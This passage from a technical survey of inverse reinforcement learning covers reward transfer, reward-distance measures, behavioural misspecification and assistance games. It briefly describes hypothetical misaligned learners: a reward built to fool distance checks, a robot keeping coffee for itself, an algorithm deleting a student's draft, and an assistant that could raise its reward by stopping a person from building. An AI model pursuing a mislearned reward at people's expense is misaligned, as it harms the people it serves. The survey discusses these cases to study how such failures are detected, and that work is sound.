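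Rewards did much better when the demonstrations came from several environments. With even differences, every method that used several environments had a shortfall of about 3, compared with 4.91 for the best imitation method. With uneven differences, the choice of environments mattered a great deal. Cycling through them gave a shortfall of 19.59, barely better than the 20.01 of a policy cloned from one environment, while choosing them actively reduced the shortfall to 12.63.

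An engineer who can watch the demonstrator in only one environment needs some other reason to trust the recovered reward, such as good evidence that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state. Assuming a state-only reward worked for the disabled ant, where a policy trained on AIRL's reward did much better than the copied GAIL policy.

The table shows only the worst of 1,000 random environments. Real changes, such as a closed bridge, usually leave most of the dynamics unchanged, and a reward learned in one environment might still outperform a copied policy in typical cases.

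## How can a partly determined reward be checked and used?

A learner trained in a new environment on a recovered reward can do worse than a policy copied from the demonstrator. How well the reward fits the demonstrations does not predict this, so an engineer would want another check before training on it. In experiments where researchers wrote the demonstrator's reward themselves, the obvious check is to compare it directly with the recovered reward.

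### Comparing rewards

Comparing the recovered reward with the true one number by number is misleading. Suppose the good room is worth 1 to the visitor with two doors. A recovered reward that gives it 100 is off by 99 but still ranks every policy correctly. If the room is worth 0.01 and the recovered reward gives it −0.01, the difference is only 0.02, but the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to measuring distance by squared differences. Potential shaping causes a similar problem because it can change every number in a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

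Better measures remove these harmless differences and compare what is left. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which first replaces each reward $r$ with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big] .$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ cancels the change. The term for leaving $s'$ does the same for the potential of the next state, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.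 Correlation does not depend on scale, so rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiple are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a learner with the optimal policy for $\hat r$ falls short on the demonstrator's reward by at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|r_E\|_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_E,\hat r) .$$

Here $\|r_E\|_2$ is the typical size of the reward. $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution, and infinite if the distribution leaves out any transition those policies make. The bound holds for any dynamics, but it is loose. In a problem the size of FrozenLake, giving every transition equal weight makes $K$ as large as 1,024. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a typical reward size of 0.5, guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 then requires an EPIC distance below about 0.00001.

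EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can be very wrong there because its training data contained nothing similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD makes the same kind of adjustment but draws the next states from a model of the environment. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on a learned reward did as well as those trained on the shaped true reward it was fitted to, yet the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards was 0.69, compared with a DARD distance of 0.03. However, Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on lost performance, and they assume the dynamics will stay much the same.

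STARC (standardised reward comparison) removes redistribution over next states as well as shaping and scale. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big] ,$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as acting at random. This measures how much better each action is than following $\pi$. Dividing the result by its overall size removes the scale, and the distance $d$ between the two standardised rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\hat r$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

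$$V^{\pi_1}(r_E) - V^{\pi_2}(r_E) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(r_E) - \min_{\pi}V^{\pi}(r_E)\Big)\,d(r_E,\hat r) .$$

The constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the same quantity, so the worst-case loss is small exactly when the STARC distance is small. No measure that covers all environments at once could have such a lower bound because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, if actions have no effect, nothing is lost however different the rewards are.

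Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states. EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss, and the corresponding version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86. STARC is harder to estimate in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The researchers compared four rewards with the true one, and the estimates still put them in the expected order.

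### Why zero distance in the source isn't enough

The two-door example shows that a distance measured in the source environment is a poor guide to transfer. The demonstrator's reward is 1 for being in the good room, and the recovered reward is 1 for going right. Under a random policy, the hall has a value of 0.5 for both rewards, and STARC's adjustment gives both 0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left, so the distance between them is zero. After someone swaps the rooms, the adjusted values for the demonstrator's reward change sign while those for the recovered reward stay the same, which makes the two exact opposites. DARD also goes from 0 to 1.

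The EPIC distance depends on which transitions we include. After the adjustment, the demonstrator's reward depends only on which room the visitor enters, and the recovered reward only on which door the visitor uses. If we include only the transitions from the hall that occur in the source, the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0. If we include every combination of door and room, weighted equally, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71. EPIC can therefore detect the problem only if we include transitions that never occur in the source.

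STARC can also give the right warning if we calculate it with the target dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues recommend. For the dynamics, we need only samples from the target environment, but STARC, like the other measures, also requires the demonstrator's reward.

Engineers who don't know the true reward can still compare several recovered rewards. If rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well are far apart under the target environment's dynamics, the ambiguity matters in that environment. Gleave and colleagues suggest that recovered rewards are more likely to be right when different methods or datasets lead to similar ones. However, methods that resolve the ambiguity in the same way could all recover the same wrong reward.

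### Retraining as a test

A more direct test measures the shortfall itself by training new policies from scratch on the recovered reward in several altered environments and scoring them by the demonstrator's reward. The environments have to be altered because a wrong reward can look correct in the original one, as in the example of the two doors.

Gleave and colleagues ran this kind of test in a simulated maze where a wall blocked the way to a goal. They learned rewards in the original maze, then trained new policies both there and in a version with the wall moved. The table gives the rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward, measured on the transitions of an agent moving at random, and the new policies' scores on the true reward (higher is better).

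| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to labelled rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two AIRL rewards failed even in the original maze. The policies AIRL had trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 there, so checking only those policies would have made the rewards look good. Fu and colleagues had reported that AIRL's state-only reward worked in a similar maze, which is another sign that its performance depends heavily on the details of training.

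The "Mirage" reward was designed so that the distance measures would miss its error. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so the EPIC distance computed from random trajectories is tiny. Adding an expert's trajectories raised it to 0.40. Retraining exposes this kind of error more reliably, because optimisation steers the agent towards places the reward overvalues.

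Retraining takes a lot of computation, and a low score may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Training another policy on the true reward in the same environment helps to separate these causes, but not perfectly. In the altered maze, for example, the reward fitted to preferences led to a better score than the true reward did. Good results also apply only to the changes that were tested. If the demonstrator is a person whose reward nobody knows, someone has to judge the new behaviour by watching it.

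### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

In practice, engineers estimate a reward from limited demonstrations and train the learner on the estimate. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses what happens to the errors in this process. It assumes access to demonstrations from a soft-optimal demonstrator in the source environment and a reward-free record of how the target environment responds to actions.

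The ambiguity has to be settled first. The researchers do this with an anchor, which fixes part of the reward in every state. For instance, we might assume that one action, $a_0$, always has a reward of zero. At temperature 1, the source equations are then

$$q_1(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) + \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[q_1(s',a_0)\big], \qquad \hat r(s,a) = q_1(s,a) - q_1(s,a_0) .$$

The auxiliary function $q_1$ combines how often the demonstrator takes an action with where that action leads. The reward of an action is the difference between its $q_1$ and the anchor's. In the target environment, the learner has to solve the usual soft Bellman equation for this reward:

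$$Q_2(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}\big[V_2(s')\big] .$$

The usual approach first solves the source equation approximately, then freezes the resulting reward and solves the target equation. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the residuals (right-hand side minus left) of the source and target equations. Any residual $b_1$ left after the first step becomes an error in the reward, which carries over to the target problem.

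The alternative is to solve both equations as one optimisation problem, in which the source estimate can still adjust. Near the solution, this is equivalent to replacing the target residual with

$$b_2 + M b_1, \qquad M = (I-\Pi)(I-\gamma_1 P_1)^{-1} ,$$

where $\Pi$ replaces the value of every action with the anchor's, and $P_1$ averages the anchor's value over the next states. If $q_1$ is wrong by $\Delta$, then $b_2$ changes by $(I-\Pi)\Delta$ and $b_1$ by $-(I-\gamma_1P_1)\Delta$. Multiplying the second change by $M$ gives $-(I-\Pi)\Delta$, which cancels the first. To first order, the errors in the target equation are therefore

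$$\text{two steps: } e_1 + e_2 - M b_1 \qquad\qquad \text{jointly: } e_1 + e_2 ,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ come from having limited data on the source and target transitions. Solving jointly doesn't reduce those errors. It also has little to offer if the first step already solves the source equation almost exactly, since $b_1$ is then close to zero.

The researchers tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They changed the dynamics, discount factor and temperature between source and target, and used no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target temperature of 0.05, joint estimation reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policies improved much less, with their shortfall dropping from 0.171 to 0.168. At temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4, the shortfall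 dropped by about 4% and 1%. Reward error was again a poor guide to behaviour, because a variant of the joint method that started from the two-step solution had more than three times the reward error of the two-step method, but its policy was as good as the original joint method's.

Joint estimation does not determine which reward is right. In the two-door problem, the visitor has no choices left to make after entering a room, so the anchor would have to be an assumption about each room's value, which is what we wanted to learn. If that assumption were wrong, the method would still transfer it accurately to the new environment.

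### Choosing among the rewards that fit

If no anchor is credible, we can choose a policy with the whole set of fitting rewards in mind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose guarding against the worst of them. For a learner in a new environment with dynamics $P'$, their rule selects the policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\big(V^{*}_{P'}(r) - V^{\pi}_{P'}(r)\big) ,$$

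where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, limited in size. The result also shows how large the shortfall could be. If it is too large, the evidence isn't sufficient for the task.

This is generally hard to compute for a whole policy, so their algorithm, Rob-ReL, instead estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value under any fitting reward and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object, and the true difference between two policies is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, the fitting rewards gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while a prediction from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice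 prefers.

Guarding against the worst case can make a learner very cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead minimise the average shortfall over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average shortfall is optimal for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

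For a soft-optimal demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$, every fitting reward is $\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ plus terms that depend on an arbitrary value function $v$. Lazzati and Metelli weight all value functions between a negative limit and the corresponding positive one equally, so those terms average to zero and the centroid is $\log\pi_E$ up to scale. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other in the states the demonstrator visits. Both rewards are easy to estimate from demonstrations alone, but they contain little more information than the policy.

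A learner that optimises the centroid without the bonus for randomness still plans. In a simulated grid where the effects of the arrow actions were reversed, it tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the places the demonstrator had visited. This is right only if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the centroid can lead to errors in new environments, but defend it as the best choice on average when nothing else is known.

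However, "on average" depends on how we weight the rewards. The table applies several rules to the two doors after the rooms are swapped. The last column allows any fitting reward with entries between −1 and 1.

| Rule | Behaviour after the swap | Shortfall on the demonstrator's reward | Worst possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator's policy | Right 73% of the time | 0.73 | 2.19 |
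| Average, weighting value functions equally | Always right | 1 | 3 |
| Average, weighting rewards between −1 and 1 equally | Either door | 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Guard against the worst reward | Toss a coin | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two averages lead to different recommendations from the same demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli object to weighting rewards between −1 and 1 equally, because it makes some demonstrator policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any data. Their weighting avoids this in the source environment, but they show that it may not in a different environment. Neither weighting provides evidence about whether the visitor cares about doors or rooms.

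The average is a reasonable choice if the engineer has grounds for the weighting and can tolerate an occasional bad result. If a single failure would do serious harm, guarding against the worst case is safer, although it can mean tossing a coin between the doors, which is a poor solution. The engineer could also use Rob-ReL to decide between a policy trained on the recovered reward and one copied from the demonstrator. If the trained policy is better in the target environment under every reward that fits, the ambiguity doesn't affect the decision.

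## What if the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes?

Guarding against the worst reward that fits the demonstrations helps only if the demonstrator's own reward is among those that fit. Whether it is depends on the behavioural model, the assumed rule that links a reward to behaviour. People don't follow any simple rule of this kind. They act from habit, misjudge odds, overlook options and put things off.

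A maximum-entropy fit can adjust only the reward, so it attributes any regular pattern in the behaviour to the reward, whatever the cause. Suppose a ferry would suit the commuter better than the bridge, but the commuter has never heard of it. The model wrongly includes the ferry in the choice set, the options the commuter is actually choosing between. After 1,000 evenings on the bridge, the fit implies with 95% confidence that the ferry is worth at least 5.8 less than the bridge, at a temperature of 1. After 10,000 evenings the figure is 8.1, so more data strengthen the wrong conclusion. Skalse and Abate note that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found in 2020 that errors in the choice set can be catastrophic.

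Mistakes that consistently go the same way do much more harm than occasional random slips, which the model expects. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the time needed, as people usually do. An algorithm that assumed the student had a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

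### Impatience read as taste

For example, the model may assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose a hungry person can stop at a bakery for an immediate reward of 1 or walk three steps to a restaurant for a reward of 3. The person is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the restaurant is worth $0.5^3 \times 3 = 0.375$ to them now. The bakery's value is 0.625 higher, so a soft-optimal person at temperature 1 goes there 65% of the time.

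Now an analyst who knows that the bakery is worth 1 assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The analyst has to explain the same lead of 0.625:

$$1 - 0.9^3\,\hat r = 0.625, \qquad \hat r = 0.51 .$$

The model fits the demonstrations perfectly, but the recovered reward for the restaurant is about half the reward for the bakery, when the true reward is three times as large. If the two were next door to each other, the person would choose the restaurant 88% of the time. A learner trained on the recovered reward would choose it 38% of the time, or never if the learner had no bonus for randomness.

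Watching the same person elsewhere can expose the error. When the restaurant is one step away, the person goes there 62% of the time, while the analyst's model predicts 37%. The two observations determine both the reward and the discount factor, because the restaurant's discounted value is four times as high at one step as at three, which implies a discount factor of 0.5. But this calculation assumes that the person discounts by the same factor at every step. Skalse and Abate point out that a large body of behavioural research suggests people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and gently over the far future. In that case, changing the discount factor would not be enough, and the analyst would need a different discounting formula.

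### What the standard models tolerate

Most of the theory concerns two models of a fallible demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator follows the 2007 action-by-action rule at some temperature, with the value of each action, $Q^*$, calculated as if all later actions will be optimal. The causal-entropy model instead uses soft values, which include a bonus for randomness in later actions.

Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators can favor different actions under the same reward. Suppose one street leads to a single café worth 1 and another leads to a square with three cafés worth 0.5 each. At temperature 1, a Boltzmann-rational visitor compares 1 with 0.5 and takes the first street 62% of the time. A soft-optimal visitor values the square at $0.5 + \log 3 \approx 1.6$ and goes there 65% of the time. An analyst who watched the soft-optimal visitor but assumed Boltzmann rationality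 would conclude that the cafés on the square are worth 1.6 each, and would send a learner there instead of to the better café.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors each model tolerates, assuming unlimited data and a learner that stays in the source environment. Their stricter standard requires the recovered reward to rank all policies correctly, and their looser one requires only the right optimal policies.

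| Assumed model | Errors that keep the whole ranking right | Errors that keep the optimal policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong temperature | Any, if the best actions are still the most frequent |
| Causal-entropy | Wrong temperature | Only if the behaviour is also soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies |

A wrong temperature does not change the ranking because behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. If the true temperature is 2 and we assume 1, we recover the reward at half its size. The size still matters if an engineer adds another term, such as a fixed penalty for speeding, because that term would then count for twice as much as intended. The result also requires one temperature for all states, so it does not cover a driver who chooses carefully in heavy traffic and carelessly on empty roads.

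The Boltzmann model's greater tolerance does not guarantee that the recovered reward will work in a new environment. Fitting the model gives the highest $Q^*$ in each state to the action the demonstrator takes most often. So if the best action is the most frequent one, it is also optimal for the recovered reward. But we could find the same policy without a reward, by copying the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state.

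### When a small error matters

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the looser standard. The reason is the same as for transfer. If an analyst fits the reward using mistaken dynamics, shaping and redistribution that leave the optimal policy unchanged under those dynamics can change it under the real ones. Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2021 that is meant to reduce the errors caused by mistaken dynamics.

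In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured errors in the recovered reward by the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and puts almost any two unrelated rewards about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 holds for the error in the reward. The discounting theorem requires only that the demonstrator's actions have some effect on where it goes. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward.

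These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. In the restaurant example, assuming a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 gives a value of 2.83 instead of 3, a small error. The error can be large only if the algorithm is free to return large rewards that offset each other at the assumed discount factor but not at the true one, as in the example of the stop on the way to a destination.

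Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid such cases, provided that the set still contains the true one. An extreme example is to allow only reward functions that reward a single transition, in which case the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

A third theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, whether they come from a slightly wrong model or from too few demonstrations. If a behavioural model is continuous, as both the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can come with a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1. For example, a visitor who prefers the right-hand door by 0.001 uses it 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference uses it 49.975% of the time, so opposite rewards produce almost identical policies. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because a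 reward can be large overall even when the part that affects choices is tiny.

STARC ignores the size of a reward, so this theorem can sound worse than it is. At these doors, the loss from confusing the two visitors is at most 0.001 per visit. The loss can be much larger in a new environment, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, where the demonstrator was almost optimal for the negative of its own reward.

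### Simulated biases

Measuring how much misspecification matters in more ordinary cases requires demonstrators whose rewards and biases are both known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the transition probabilities gives an optimist, changing the discounting gives a short-sighted agent, and changing how gains and losses count gives a loss-averse one. The agents acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and the true reward was one of 64 candidates. They used exact Bayesian inference to recover the reward, so none of the errors came from a poor inference algorithm.

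When the inference treated these agents as Boltzmann-rational, it did very badly, in some cases worse than leaving all 64 candidates equally likely. This can happen because the wrong model treats every biased choice as evidence of what the agent values. In a small grid, for example, a short-sighted agent walked to a nearby prize because it didn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. The Boltzmann model could fit this behavior only if the nearby prize was assigned almost as much value as the distant one.

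An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as using a low discount factor for an agent that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. These results are more encouraging than the theorems, probably because the 64 candidates could differ only in the rewards for leaving three of the states, which left little room for large rewards that offset each other.

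Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a demonstrator more informative if the analyst knows about it. In a driving simulator, a car had to merge into the next lane, and the driver's concern for speed had one of four strengths. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the strength, and the inference had a log loss of 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing among the four options. Some drivers who planned only three steps ahead cared enough about speed to leave the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as narrowing four options to two. The inference was given the exact planning horizon, which an analyst would have to estimate for real drivers.

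### Learning the bias along with the reward

One repair is to build particular biases into the model and infer them together with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for plans that change as a temptation gets closer. They showed participants one of two episodes of an agent choosing where to eat and asked them to explain its behaviour. In both cases, the model's three best kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and preferences rated above inconsistency over time. This is evidence that the model's inferences about others are roughly like people's, but it can't show that either are correct, because the agent was fictional.

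Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's way of planning from data. Their twelve simulated demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells. One demonstrator was optimal, five were biased in different ways, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network modelled the demonstrator's planning, taking a grid and a reward and returning a policy. Once the network was trained, they could use it to infer the reward that best explained a policy. They then planned optimally for that reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

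| How the network learned to plan | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| From simulated optimal agents | 67.0% |
| From simulated Boltzmann-rational agents | 79.7% |
| From the demonstrator, on 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Jointly with the rewards, after starting as an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Jointly with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming a model of the demonstrator, but the network's approximate planning was itself a source of error. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, from 86.9% with the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, including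 biased ones, where the exact calculation did best. But it scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below the learned planners. The task was also forgiving, because a learner could do well just by finding the best square and staying on it.

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the version that scored 2.6% predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the next best. So a model can predict behaviour better than other models, even in altered environments, and still contain a useless reward.

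### Can behaviour and simplicity separate reward from bias?

The 2.6% is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns rewards into policies. We can observe only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. If the planner can be anything, every reward is consistent with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$.

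Several absurd pairs therefore explain any behaviour perfectly:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that greedily takes the best immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends, with the negative of the person's true reward

The third pair describes someone who hates the good room and plans as badly as possible, rather than someone who likes it and plans well. Watching the person in more environments can't rule this out, because the negated pair produces the same behavior in all of them. By contrast, a second environment can often reduce the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known.

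When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't work either. Given a program for the simplest pair that explains the behaviour, a few more lines of code can apply its planner to its reward to get the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into either of the first two absurd pairs. Those pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Adding two minus signs turns any sensible pair into its negation, so the two have nearly the same complexity.

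They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every human bias and its strength. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Critics have replied that a long description of human biases proves little by itself, since the laws of physics also take a long time to write out and simplicity still helps us find them. The conjecture depends on whether any program can produce human behaviour without containing something like human goals and human planning. If none can, the absurd pairs must contain the sensible one in some form, so they are no simpler. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't answer the rest of the argument. At best it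 shows that the sensible pair is as simple as the absurd ones, and the negated reward is still as simple as the true one.

A stronger reply is that nobody needs to infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and say we also need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can be quite weak. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, starting the network as an optimal planner raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%, because it made the negated explanation hard to reach. The maximum-entropy method makes a much stronger assumption by fixing the planner completely. This rules out the absurd pairs of planner and reward, but leaves chance as the only explanation for a mistake.

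A follow-up paper, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), argues that if a person's policy is known, either their preferences or their irrationality can be deduced from the other. This is too optimistic for behaviour in a single environment, because the causal-entropy model specifies exactly how the demonstrator errs, yet a complete record of its choices still leaves one free number in the reward for every state.

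## Should the learner be trained on the demonstrator's reward at all?

Even if engineers knew the demonstrator's reward exactly, they might do better to train the learner on a different one. The reward may be about the demonstrator personally, and a learner with a different body or less foresight may serve the demonstrator better by pursuing something else.

### Whose reward is it?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. A robot could learn this by watching, but nobody wants a robot that tries to get coffee for itself. The demonstrations can't distinguish the reward "the agent has coffee" from "this person has coffee", because the two are the same as long as the person is the only agent. They differ once the robot acts too. If one cup is left, a robot trained on the first reward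 keeps it, while a robot trained on the second gives it to the person.

Engineers can fix this without more data by making the reward refer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot always try to maximise the person's reward, which it learns about as it goes. They see a harder problem in the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would instead show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

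They therefore model the situation as a game between a person and a robot. At the start, chance draws a state $s_0$ and a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big] .$$

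Neither player gets anything extra for teaching or learning, but both can pay off because they raise the shared total.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees which items the person made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

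Let $\theta$ be 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its best policy is to optimize the average reward it considers possible, with $\theta = 0.25$, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the expert makes one of each instead, the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the expert's output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

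For any $\theta$, two staples give a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$, two paperclips give $92\theta$, and one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore best when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. In that range, the robot's estimate of 0.5 is usually a little wrong, but it leads to the behaviour the person wants. So a demonstrator who cares about the result has a reason to deliberately depart from the behavioural model.

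Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 500 random rewards, using the 2008 maximum-entropy method for the robot. The simulated person gave either an expert demonstration or an instructive one, chosen to maximise

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the demonstration's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect under the true reward, and $\eta$ is the weight given to teaching. In the paper's example, the expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstration also visited a second good area. With instructive demonstrations, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and behaved better, whether the reward had 3 features or 10. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path,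 which few real teachers would know.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the same kind of game to a much larger problem and tested it with real people. Their assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human helper, built 3%. Human participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. The assistant had to infer only which house the person wanted, because the researchers had fixed the form of the reward in advance.

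A standard training algorithm learned almost nothing in this game, partly because the builder's actions made the shared reward noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and the share of the house it built rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant could get more reward by stopping the person from building. The reward for having coffee has the same fault, although here the assistant is rewarded only for blocks the person wants.

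Even with a shared reward, finding the best pair of policies is hard. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), exact planning for these games is still too slow to do while a robot is running. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preferences can change every round. It gives both players efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

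### A different body

A penalty that matters to the demonstrator may not matter when a robot does the work. Suppose a cup of coffee is worth 10 to someone, each second spent fetching it subtracts 1, and the trip takes them 5 seconds. Their total reward is 5. A slow robot that needs 30 seconds would score −20 on the same reward, so it would stay where it is.

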